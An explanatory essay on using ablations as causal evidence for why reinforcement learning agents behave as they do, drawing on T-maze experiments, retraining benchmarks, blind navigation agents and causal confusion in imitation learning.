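# Ablation studies as causal evidence for why a reinforcement learning agent behaves as it does

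## What is an ablation, and which questions about behaviour can it answer?

An ablation removes, masks or replaces part of a system to measure what that part was doing. Machine-learning engineers run ablations routinely, mostly to find out whether a component improves the score. Ablations can also provide causal evidence about behaviour. Suppose a walking robot shuffles, and its designers train a new one without the penalty on energy use that they gave the first. If the new robot lifts its feet, the penalty becomes a serious candidate for the cause of the shuffle.

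Such evidence matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns its behaviour by trial and error instead of having it written in advance. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* that the designers of such an agent know its architecture, algorithm and training data but still cannot in general predict what it will do.

### A maze with two kinds of floor

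One of their test environments is small but can illustrate all the basic terms. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze. A pill lies at the end of the left or right arm, and the floor is either grass or sand. The episode ends when the agent reaches the end of an arm.

What the agent receives at each step is its observation, and one separable part of it, such as the floor texture, is an observation channel. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action; here a neural network with some memory computes it. The reward is a number that the environment returns at each step, positive when the agent picks up the pill. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

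G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a pill worth 1 that the agent reaches at step 5 adds 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the return, so a direct route gives a higher return than a detour. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the return tends to rise.

A training run is one complete course of this adjustment, from an untrained network to a finished agent. Chance affects the starting weights, which mazes come up, and the exploratory moves. The seed is the number that fixes all these random choices. The finished agent is Train(c, s), where c is the recipe (the reward, the observations, the network, the algorithm and the training mazes) and s is the seed. The same recipe with a different seed gives a different agent.

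Comparing agents requires a behavioural measure, B, such as the share of episodes in which the agent turns left. The score is one possible measure, but often a poor one for explaining behaviour. Bista (2026) argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that reward is a signal for optimisation and not automatically a scientific measurement. In the maze, for example, an agent that collects the pill every time gets the same score whether it steers by the pill or by the floor.

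### From lesions to programs

Ablation is modelled on lesion studies in neuroscience. According to *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018), many early insights into what individual brain regions do came from studying the changes that followed damage to them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting neural networks, cautiously states that when a lesion impairs a behaviour, researchers assume the region is involved in producing it. This does not establish what the region contributes. For example, cutting the nerves to the hand prevents handwriting, but knowledge of spelling is not stored in those nerves.

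Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, carried the word "ablation" over into computing in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Engineers had designed every component of those systems but could not say how much each one contributed to the whole. Removing a component was a way to find out, provided the rest of the system still worked, if less well. In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, writing on how to evaluate AI programs, noted that many programs collapsed when a component was removed. They recommended replacing the component instead, for example using exhaustive search in place of a clever control strategy. They also thought it uninteresting to show only that a removal has some effect. If one switches off a cache (a store of earlier results that saves recomputing them), the informative finding is which types of problem the program then handles worse, and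 why the others are unaffected.

Work on neural networks has largely followed the advice about substitution. Besides setting a network's internal activations to zero, *Causal Abstraction* lists three common replacements: the average activation over a set of inputs, the original activation plus random noise, and the activation the network produced for another input. The choice of replacement is part of the experiment, because replacements that remove the same information can differ in other ways. For example, a blank camera image and one from a different episode both hide the true image from an agent, but the blank one may be unlike anything the agent saw in training.

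### Watching and intervening

Researchers use ablations because watching an agent, however long, can fail to reveal what causes its behaviour. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this with two agents. They trained one on only two mazes, one with a sand floor and the pill on the left, and one with a grass floor and the pill on the right. They trained the other on all four combinations of floor type and pill location. Both agents then collected the pill almost every time in the first two mazes.

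A small causal model shows where the ambiguity comes from. Let R be the location of the pill, F the floor, T the arm that the agent ends up in, and C the unseen choice of maze that settles both R and F:

R = f_R(C),  F = f_F(C),  T = f_T(R, F, U)

U stands for the remaining randomness. C is a confound because it moves the pill and the floor together, so T will correlate with R even if the agent ignores the pill. Intervening on R breaks the link between pill and floor. The do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, denotes such an intervention. The expression do(R = left) means replacing the equation for R with R = left and leaving the other equations alone. P(T = left | R = left) is the frequency of left turns in mazes where the pill happens to lie on the left, whereas P(T = left | do(R = left)) is their frequency when an experimenter has put it there regardless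 of the floor.

Déletang and colleagues randomly placed each agent in one of the two paired mazes, moved the pill to the other arm with probability one half, and recorded where the agent went. They did the same with the floor. The table gives their estimates, from 1,000 episodes, of how often the agent went left. Where they reported the rate of going right, the table shows one minus that rate.

| Condition | Agent trained on two mazes | Agent trained on four mazes |
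|---|---|---|
| Pill happens to be left / right | 0.996 / 0.013 | 0.996 / 0.004 |
| Experimenter puts pill left / right | 0.536 / 0.527 | 0.996 / 0.004 |
| Experimenter makes floor grass / sand | 0.996 / 0.013 | 0.515 / 0.503 |

Without intervention, the two columns are nearly the same. Under intervention, moving the pill from right to left changes the two-maze agent's rate of going left by 0.009 and the four-maze agent's by 0.992. For the floor the pattern reverses, with 0.983 against 0.012. (In the paper's text sand goes with left, while in its results the two-maze agent goes left on grass. One of the labels looks like a slip, but the conclusion holds either way.)

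The arithmetic behind the drop from 0.996 to 0.536 is worth following. The plain conditional probability is a weighted average over floors:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

In the paired mazes a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so only one term counts, and in that term the agent goes left. For the intervention, the weights change:

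P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

Both floors now have a weight of about one half each. The two-maze agent goes left on one and right on the other, so the sum is about 0.5. Watching the agent in the paired mazes could not have supplied the extra term, because those mazes never have a left-hand pill on the "wrong" floor, and somebody had to build a maze that does.

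### Ablating before training and after it

An experimenter can intervene at two points in an agent's history. A training ablation takes part i out of the recipe and trains new agents without it. Writing c∖i for the recipe without the part, and E_s for an average over seeds, the effect is

E_s[B(Train(c, s))] − E_s[B(Train(c∖i, s))]

A test-time ablation leaves the finished policy as it is and changes something it meets or contains: an input, a feature of the surroundings, an internal activation. If X is the thing changed and x′ its replacement, the effect is

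B(π) − B(π under do(X = x′))

The first formula compares the population of agents that the full recipe tends to produce with the population that the reduced recipe tends to produce. Its averages may not describe any individual agent. If half of the seeds produced floor-followers and half produced pill-followers, for example, the mean would describe neither group. The second formula applies to one particular agent and doesn't show what other agents trained with the same recipe would do.

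Déletang and colleagues' experiment contains both comparisons. Switching the pill or the floor after training is a test-time intervention. Comparing the two agents is a training ablation that removes the fixed pairing of floor and pill. The evidence from the intervention is much stronger than the evidence from the ablation, because a thousand episodes show reliably how this two-maze agent behaves, but the experiment has only one agent per training setup. Bista calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". That description fits this result as a claim about what two-maze training generally produces, although the mechanism behind it is very plausible.

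The training effect of a channel can be about zero even when its test-time effect is large. Let B be the rate at which an agent collects the pill in the two paired mazes, and suppose that the designers delete the floor from the observations before training. The new agents would have to rely on the pill, and the four-maze agent is evidence that agents of this type can learn to do so. They would presumably succeed nearly always, as the original two-maze agent does, so the training effect of the floor channel would be about zero. If the designers instead fix the floor at grass for the trained two-maze agent while the pill keeps changing sides, the agent walks to the same arm every time and finds the pill in half of the episodes, a test-time effect of about 0.5. This agent depends on the floor, although agents do not need the floor to learn the task.

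Reward terms, which add up to the total reward, are the opposite case. An ordinary trained policy receives observations as input but not the reward, so setting the reward to zero after training does not change its actions, even if the reward caused the whole behaviour. The same is true of an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that designers add to shape the network's internal representation. Only a training ablation can show the effects of such parts.

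### Why the same seed does not give a twin

It is tempting to get from populations back to the individual by rerunning one seed without the part. The question is then a counterfactual one: what would this agent have been like, had the recipe lacked part i and everything else, the random choices included, stayed the same? As a definition this is sound. Once the seed is fixed, Train is a deterministic function, and

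D_i(s) = B(Train(c, s)) − B(Train(c∖i, s))

has a definite value for each s.

Obtaining that value takes some care, since fixing a program's seed alone does not remove all variation. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) controlled every source of randomness they identified in training with deep Q-learning, a method in which a network learns to estimate the return each action will bring. They then reintroduced the sources one at a time and found that a single source could substantially change the agent's performance.

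A deeper problem is that, even with perfect control, the two runs drift apart for reasons that have little to do with part i. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this happens. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, added a tiny disturbance to one copy, and finished training both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on.

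The networks Kwok and colleagues tested processed images and language, and none learned by reinforcement. Reinforcement learning would probably be worse in this respect, because an agent produces its own data by acting, whereas Kwok and colleagues could feed both copies the same data. One different step early on changes the rest of the episode, and therefore what the agent learns from it. An ablation is also a much larger disturbance than changing one weight. Removing an observation channel changes the shape of the first layer, and removing a component that drew random numbers can shift every later draw, so that two runs with the same seed no longer use the same random numbers at the same points.

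Let σ² be the variance of B across seeds, the same for both recipes, and ρ the correlation between runs that share a seed. The variance of D_i(s) is then 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the two runs differed only through the effect of the ablation, ρ would be close to 1 and a single pair would be nearly enough to measure that effect. As the runs diverge for other reasons, ρ falls towards 0, and sharing a seed becomes no better than using two different ones. How far ρ falls has to be measured, since two networks can have different weights and still behave alike on the chosen measure. A researcher can check by rerunning the full recipe with a trivial change. If that changes B as much as the ablation did, the single pair is no evidence about part i.

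Averaging over seeds removes the problem for claims about the training recipe. For claims about one agent, starting from a network that has already learned something partly reduces the problem. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than fresh ones, though with large differences between tasks. Ablating a part late in a run is also more likely to produce an agent recognisably similar to the original, but it only shows what the part contributed from that point on.

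### Four things that "why" can mean

Several explanations of why the two-maze agent went left are true at once. One is that its training mazes always paired this floor with a pill on the left. This pairing is the training factor that produced the behaviour, and the evidence for that comes from a training ablation, which involves training new agents without the pairing, using more than one seed.

Another answer is that the floor under the agent is of the "left" type. This answer identifies the input that drives the behaviour now, and changing the observations or the surroundings at test time gives direct evidence about it. A further answer is that certain units in the network respond to floor texture and pass their signal on to the choice of action. Déletang and colleagues treated their agents as black boxes, so for this maze that answer is a guess. Testing it would require ablating those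 units at test time.

People also say that the agent went left to get the pill, which is a claim about the behaviour's purpose. Déletang and colleagues come close to this sense when they ask whether the agent "intended to collect the pills" or was responding to the floor. Their intervention establishes which cue guided the agent, but not what it was aiming for, which no ablation measures directly.

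Evidence for one of these answers is weak evidence for another. If someone had only held the floor fixed for the two-maze agent and seen its success fall by half, they might have wrongly concluded that no agent can learn the maze without attending to the floor, which the four-maze agent disproves. Conversely, a factor that shaped the agent during training can be absent afterwards. An auxiliary loss may shape the network for millions of steps, but it is not part of the finished agent, so searching the agent's inputs would not reveal it.

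### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation is usually described as a test of necessity. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), for example, says that ablating a component shows whether the observed behaviour needs it. A component is necessary only relative to a particular training recipe or trained agent. Part of a recipe is necessary for a behaviour if agents trained with the rest of the recipe do not show that behaviour. An input or internal unit is necessary for a trained agent's behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the experimenter replaces that input or unit. Because results vary across seeds and episodes, researchers mostly measure how often the behaviour occurs, and "necessary" comes to mean that the behaviour becomes much rarer after the ablation.

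To test whether a part is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers add it to a system that lacks it, or keep it and remove the rest. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* cites an example of the second method from image recognition, in which researchers masked the foreground of images to check that a classifier was not relying on the background. If the classifier had still been correct, the background would have been sufficient for its success.

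In the maze, the floor is sufficient to determine which arm the two-maze agent chooses, almost regardless of where the pill is. The pairing of floor and pill in training looks necessary for this habit, based on a comparison of one agent trained with the pairing and one trained without it. It is less clear whether the pairing is sufficient. Déletang and colleagues describe the floor as the more salient feature, and if the pill had been conspicuous and the floor barely visible, the same pairing might have produced an agent that follows the pill.

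A null result does not prove that a part was unused, because another part may have compensated for its removal, or the measure may have been unable to detect the effect. In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows that accuracy already at its floor cannot register further damage, and that accuracy near its ceiling can hide a loss of confidence that leaves the answer unchanged. A positive result can also mislead, since removing almost anything from a working system may do some general harm. The paper therefore requires an effect to exceed that of removing comparable parts, on data not used to choose which part to remove. Five of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in a text, met that standard. Even for those five, the evidence that they contributed specifically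 to the task under study, rather than to the model's performance in general, was not robust.

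## Which observations does the policy act on?

Moving the pill and the floor independently was enough to tell the two T-maze agents apart because both features were in place before either agent moved. Usually, though, an agent's observations depend partly on what it has just done, so its movements can carry information from one moment to the next. An experimenter who tests only the obvious channels will miss this.

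### A memory kept in the corridor

Déletang and colleagues built a second maze to look for such a hidden memory. A tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, left for grass and right for sand. The agent sees only the tiles next to its body, so the cue is out of view before the turn. One agent had an LSTM, a network layer that carries information forward from step to step, and it reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The other had no internal memory but still reached the correct end with probability 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand.

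The agents' routes suggest how an agent could reach the correct end without memory. Both agents kept to the left half of the corridor after grass and to the right half after sand, in at least 98% of episodes. An agent beside the left wall doesn't need to remember the grass, since its position holds the same information. To see which agent relied on this, the researchers let each one pass the cue, then pushed it across to the opposite wall after three steps. The LSTM agent still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, whereas the memoryless agent's success probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand.

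Success near zero means that the agent went to the end that matched its new wall, so it was using its position to choose. A fall to about 0.5 would have suggested that the push had only destroyed the information. The LSTM agent had walked along the same walls when nobody pushed it, which shows that a policy can leave a usable trace in its surroundings without depending on that trace.

Blanking the floor channel would probably not have separated these two agents. Both would lose the cue if the experimenter blanked it from the start, and neither would lose anything if the experimenter waited until the tile was out of view.

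### From the door to the key to the reward

An observation can also matter because it prompts an action that leads to a reward later. In another of Déletang and colleagues' environments, a reward is behind a door that is sometimes open and sometimes closed, and the key is in the room with the agent. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, while agent B trained only with closed doors and fetches the key every time. Both collect the reward in nearly every episode (0.977 for A and 0.991 for B), so their scores don't show whether the state of the door affects what they do.

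Let D be the state of the door, K whether the agent takes the key and R whether it gets the reward. The researchers estimated how much D influences R by way of K:

f(D = d) = Σ_k P(R = 1 | do(K = k)) · P(K = k | do(D = d))

| Quantity | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rate when the experimenter forces the agent to take the key | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Reward rate when the experimenter prevents it | 0.497 | 0.334 |
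| Rate of taking the key, door closed | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Rate of taking the key, door open | 0.513 | 0.996 |

Because K has only two values, f(closed) − f(open) is the effect of the key on the reward multiplied by the effect of the door on taking the key. For agent A, this is (0.979 − 0.497) × (0.998 − 0.513) = 0.482 × 0.485 ≈ 0.234. For agent B, it is 0.659 × 0.002 ≈ 0.001. The state of the door therefore changes agent A's behaviour but has almost no effect on agent B's.

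The figure of 0.234 averages the value of the key over open and closed doors, although a key is useless at an open one. It does not mean that closing the door raises agent A's success by 23 percentage points. Agent A succeeded slightly less often with the door closed (0.960) than with it open (0.995). The 0.497 presumably combines open-door episodes, which nearly all succeeded, with closed-door episodes, which nearly all failed. If so, the route through the key is worth about 0.48 when the door is closed and roughly nothing when it is open, and 0.234 is the average of the two.

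The factor 0.485 is more useful than the product for explaining behaviour because it measures what the agent does. It also qualifies the paper's description of agent A as appearing to take the key only when the door is closed, since A took the key about half the time when the door was open. Given agent B's 0.334, if half the doors were open, B must have failed in at least a third of the open-door episodes when it had no key. Training B only on closed doors seems to have left it often unable to finish the task without the key, even when the door is open and the key is unnecessary.

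### What to put in place of a channel

Altering the observation before it reaches the policy is often easier than changing the world, for example by pushing the agent across a corridor. The observation can be written as (x, z), where x is the channel under test and z is everything else. The experimenter replaces x with x′ and gives the policy (x′, z). The result depends on the choice of x′, just as the result of replacing an internal activation depends on the replacement value.

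| Replacement for the channel | What the replacement preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | Nothing about the present situation, though the constant may have a meaning of its own | What does this policy do if the channel always shows this value? |
| The channel's average | Its typical level | What does this policy do without the channel's variation? |
| The episode's own values in shuffled order | The values but not their timing | Does this policy need the right value at the right moment? |
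| Values from another episode | Realistic values in a realistic order | Does this policy need the channel to match the present situation? |
| Values drawn to fit the other channels | Whatever the other channels predict | Does this policy need what only this channel provides? |
| Nothing, with new agents trained without the channel | All the other channels | Can agents learn this behaviour some other way? |

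For the two-maze agent from the T-maze, the result of ablating the floor channel depends heavily on what replaces it. Suppose the channel is 0 for sand and 1 for grass. Replacing it with its average, 0.5, would show the agent a floor it has never seen, and we couldn't predict where it would go. Setting it to zero would put sand everywhere, and the agent would walk to the same arm every time. Using floors from other episodes would give the true floor half the time, so the agent would find the pill in about half the episodes. Drawing a floor to fit the rest of the observation would always give the true floor, because the pill's location determines the floor in the paired mazes. That ablation would therefore change nothing, even though the agent chooses its arm entirely by the floor.

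The timing of the replacement also matters. An agent with internal memory may be acting on a value it observed twenty steps ago, so replacing only the current value can leave its behaviour unchanged. Replacing the channel throughout the episode removes the earlier values too, but it changes the situations the agent later encounters.

To separate the immediate reaction from these later consequences, an experimenter can replay recorded observations and compare action probabilities without letting the agent act on the altered input:

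E[½ Σ_a |π(a | x, z) − π(a | x′, z)|]

The value is 0 if the replacement never changes the policy's action probabilities and 1 if it always moves all the probability to different actions. An agent that runs freely with the altered channel may score much worse than one would expect from this value, since one wrong action can lead to situations from which it never recovers. The free run shows the practical damage, while the replay more directly tests what the policy responds to.

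### Inputs that the agent has never met

A policy can react strongly to a change in a channel from which it never drew any information. A linear policy is enough to show why. Let the action be

a = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let x₂ have the constant value c throughout training. Since x₂ never varies, it cannot tell the agent anything. But training fixes only the sum b + w₂c, and a large w₂ with a compensating b fits the data as well as w₂ = 0. Unless the training procedure penalises large weights, nothing drives w₂ to zero. If x₂ later shifts by δ, the action shifts by w₂δ. Setting the channel to zero shifts the action by −w₂c, while setting it to its average, c, changes nothing.

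*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes how two teams in a robotics competition that year trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into motor commands. The models learned from demonstrations, not from reward. In tasks that needed only one arm, the other arm hardly moved in the demonstrations. One team found in simulation that small disturbances of the idle arm could destabilise the whole policy, and sometimes the robot collapsed. Removing the idle arm's inputs and outputs from the model avoided the problem. The account is qualitative, but it shows how an ablation could be misread. An experimenter who disturbed the idle arm's readings and saw the robot fall might conclude that the policy had been using information from that arm, when it had only failed to learn to ignore it.

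Unfamiliar values also complicate tests of channels that an agent certainly uses. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a square room. When they moved the reward elsewhere, success fell from 0.986 in the south to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. The agent must have used the reward's location to some extent, because it could hardly have done so well in the west otherwise. The drop towards the north reflects how narrow its training was. An ablation that placed the reward in the north would confuse the agent's use of the reward's location with the effect of this narrow training.

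### The network defender

Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, removed observation channels from agents that defend a simulated factory network against an intruder. Each agent receives four bits per machine. Two record whether the intruder has scanned or exploited the machine, and two record the intruder's level of access (none, user or administrator). The agent loses points every turn for each machine the intruder controls, and ten points when the intruder disrupts the main server, so a perfect score is zero.

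The main agent against an intruder that explores the network broadly was trained with the standard algorithm PPO and averaged −17.71 over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Without the "adversary scan" information, its average was −44.70, a penalty about two and a half times as large. Without "adversary access", it was −781.23, about 44 times as large as the original penalty.

Foley and colleagues describe no retraining and call their analysis "post-hoc", which they define as explanation after training, so this was apparently a test-time ablation. They do not state what value the missing bits took, and the interpretation depends on it. If the ablation set the access bits to zero and zero stands for "no access", as would be natural, the defender received constant false information that the intruder had no access, rather than no information about the intruder. A policy that cleans only infected machines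 would then leave the intruder alone for the whole episode.

Two defenders trained against a different intruder handled this one badly, averaging −145.26 and −269.64, but both did far better than the blinded expert at −781.23. This makes it more likely that blinding the expert gave it a false all-clear, or did some other damage beyond removing information. The expert's score is good evidence that the trained policy needs correct access bits, but it provides little evidence of how well a defender could manage without them. Testing that would require training a new agent. Substituting access bits from other episodes would show how much of the damage came from the false all-clear.

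Foley and colleagues also ran SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs, and it ranked access first and scan second for every agent. But for one of the agents trained against the other intruder, they report that removing the scan information did especially clear damage. They conclude that the defenders "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts". The ablation cannot support that conclusion because it measured only reward. Counting how often the agent cleaned an infected machine with and without the access bits would at least have shown how those bits affect that behaviour.

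### Retraining without the channel

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, one obvious remedy is to train a new system on the reduced input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much difference this can make in image classification. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on equally degraded images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, since the remaining pixels still contained enough information for a fairly good classifier.

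Hooker and colleagues wanted to test methods that rank pixels by importance, and they recommended retraining as part of every such test: remove the supposedly important pixels, train again and see how far accuracy drops. They illustrated the case for it with an artificial dataset of 16 inputs, of which only four carry information about the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,  label = whether z > 0

Here a has only four non-zero entries, η is noise shared by all the inputs, and ε is separate noise for each input. When the researchers began removing the 12 uninformative inputs from a fitted linear model, its accuracy soon fell. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the four informative inputs, so they treat the earlier fall as a false sign that the uninformative inputs were informative.

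The formula suggests a different reading. A good linear model can use the uninformative inputs to estimate the shared noise η and subtract it from the informative ones. When ε is small, the best weights are close to a multiple of

a − d(a·d)/|d|²

and this is generally non-zero even where a is zero. The fitted model really did rely on the uninformative inputs. Retraining hides this because the four remaining inputs also share η and can cancel it among themselves. As with the floor in the T-maze, the first model used those inputs although a model can do without them.

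Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one under study, and that accuracy may not change if another input holds the same information. But they argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on a rival method for explaining classifiers, argues more firmly that a test with retraining measures a series of new models, so it indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

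Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the removed region can matter more than anything about the model. They deleted half of each image in a collection of bird photographs, without using a model to choose which half. Retrained accuracy was 0.7099 when they deleted scattered pixels and 0.2815 when they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large hole. They then blurred the importance maps from existing methods, which cannot add information about the model, and the blurred maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons. Someone who blanks part of a robot's camera image and retrains faces the same difficulty, because the result depends on how much of the missing part can be inferred from the rest of the image.

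### Navigators that never had sight

Reinforcement learning agents can also replace a missing channel by behaving differently. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received only the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading relative to the start, with no camera, touch sensor or map. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never entered.

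A sighted agent from earlier work, which had a depth camera, reached the goal in 94.0% of episodes. The success rates show no benefit from sight, but the sighted agent took more efficient routes. When success was weighted by how close the path came to the shortest one, the blind agents scored 62.9 and the sighted agent 83.0. The comparison is not a clean ablation, because the sighted agent also trained on a larger set of houses. Still, the blind agents' behaviour leaves little doubt that they had found another method. They spent most of each episode close to a wall and followed it round obstacles, although the reward favoured quick, direct routes.

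Wijmans and colleagues proposed that the agents followed walls because they could neither see obstacles nor know the house beforehand. To test whether unfamiliarity with the house mattered, they trained an agent in a single house with a fixed coordinate system. This agent memorised the shortest paths instead of following walls, and it succeeded in every episode in that house but in none elsewhere. In this experiment, they ablated the variety of houses in training and measured wall-following, the behaviour to be explained, as well as success.

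The blind agent also relied more on memory. The researchers rebuilt its memory at each step from only its last k observations. With k = 1 the agent hardly ever reached the goal, and performance kept improving until k was about a thousand. A trained policy might fail to cope with an artificially short memory, so they also trained agents with a limit of 256 observations, and these also performed worse than agents with unlimited memory. The test-time and training ablations support the same conclusion, which is stronger evidence than either alone.

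They then looked at what the memory contained. After a blind agent finished its walk, they gave its final memory to a second blind agent, trained to use such memories, and set it the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0 for efficiency, compared with 62.9 for the first. A fairer comparison is with second agents that received an empty memory or one from an untrained network, and the gain over those was 13 points. A separate network could also reconstruct a floor plan from the memory. On average, this plan overlapped the true one by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent.

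The researchers found no conclusive evidence that a floor plan could be recovered from sighted agents. They suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task leaves them no easier solution. If so, removing the camera took away a source of information and also helped cause the map-building, so a blind agent's map is not good evidence of how a sighted agent finds its way.

Whether an agent can do without an observation channel also depends on the task. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) reports training policies on a physical flow-control system with different sets of observations. When the task was to increase drag, policies without flow measurements showed little systematic improvement, and those with them did consistently better. When the task was to reduce drag, both groups learned to perform well, though results without the measurements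 varied more. The equipment and the flow measurements were the same for both tasks, so the claim that the controller needs to sense the flow can be true for one objective and false for another.

An ablation can also remove less information than it appears to. In *Shadow* (2025), a paper on transferring skills between robots, researchers covered the robot's image with a plain silhouette in both training and evaluation. The success rate on a simulated stacking task was 0.97 without the silhouette and 0.99 with it, which shows that the policies did not need to see the arm's colours and texture. The silhouette still gives the arm's position and shape, so the experiment does not show whether the policies needed to see where the arm was.

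### When an agent does better with less

Removing an input can also improve behaviour, which strongly suggests that the policy had been using it wrongly. The best-known examples come from imitation learning, where a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well in the recordings.

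Suppose the expert brakes for long stretches, so that in 95% of frames the brake is in the same state as a moment earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the dashboard brake light is on will agree with the expert in 95% of frames. On the road, the light starts off, so the policy does not brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes. With the dashboard masked, the policy has to base its braking on the pedestrian.

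de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained one group of policies on observations that included the expert's previous action, shown as a small number on the screen in the games. Another group trained without it, with random noise in its place in the control tasks. The architectures and demonstrations were the same, and both groups learned to predict the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. When they had to play for themselves, the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert better and played worse.

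They also reprint results from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which the extra input was the car's recent path:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spread in collisions is wide, but the policy with less information did better on every measure of actual driving. An ablation that measured only prediction error would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the car's history helps.

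The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is also of interest as an ablation method. They train a single network with random channels switched off, and tell it which ones:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

G is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per channel, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Because the network was trained with every kind of mask, a missing channel is no longer unfamiliar. The researchers then let it act under different masks and fit a linear model to the returns to find which channels help. The linear model assumes that the channels' contributions add up, so it could miss channels that matter only in combination. The results also describe the network trained with masks, which may differ from an ordinary policy that someone wanted to understand.

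Later work has narrowed or extended the idea. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues added the misleading input to simplified tasks by hand, and concentrates on policies that copy the previous action when they can infer it from past observations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find which channels to mask. On a pole-balancing task, its policy performed almost as well as one whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025), which presents a method that uses records of where people look, still describes the problem as common and cites studies of it in reinforcement learning as well as imitation learning.

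Reinforcement learning partly protects against the brake-light error, because the agent acts during training and a car that never brakes would collect poor returns. It does not protect against a cue that stays reliable throughout training, as the floor did for the two-maze agent. Removing such a cue would improve behaviour only where the cue misleads, so an experimenter who suspects a proxy cue has to measure behaviour outside the training conditions.

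### Ablating a model of the agent

Sometimes researchers cannot experiment on the agent and have only records of its choices. They can instead train a network to predict those choices and ablate the network's inputs. A network that predicts the choices better may not respond to an ablation more as the agent would. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested whether it does, using simulated decision-makers whose rules he had written so that he knew the correct response.

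In one task, a simulated participant chooses repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drift over time. Here, the participant learns the options' values from its rewards and picks the best one, except for a tenth of its choices, which are random. Xie trained several networks to predict participants' choices from their past choices and rewards. He then replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's, left the past choices unchanged, and measured how much probability each network still gave to the choice actually made.

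Given the true rewards, the participant's own rule gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.70 (the geometric mean, converted from Xie's log scores). With another participant's rewards, this fell to about 0.09. A fine-tuned version of the language model LLaMA predicted nearly as well with the true rewards, at 0.68, but fell only to 0.56 with another participant's, because it had learned to rely on earlier choices, which themselves reflect earlier rewards. Someone who ran this ablation only on LLaMA might conclude that the participants paid little attention to rewards, although rewards were the only thing they learned from.

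Xie also compared the predictors' changes in choice probability with the change in the true rule. The table compares LLaMA with a simple textbook model of reward learning that has two adjustable parameters. Lower is better in both numeric columns.

| Task and predictor | Prediction loss | Error in the response to the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Four drifting options: LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.539 |
| Four drifting options: simple model | 0.556 | 0.407 |
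| Choices on a 5 × 5 map: LLaMA | 1.946 | 0.368 |
| Choices on a 5 × 5 map: simple model | 2.182 | 0.487 |

With four options, the model that predicted worse responded more faithfully. On the map, where nearby squares have similar payoffs, LLaMA both predicted better and responded more faithfully. A model that predicts well may therefore or may not respond faithfully. The LLaMA results come from one training run per setting, and the simple model uses the same learning rule as the simulated participants in the first task, which may have given it an advantage there.

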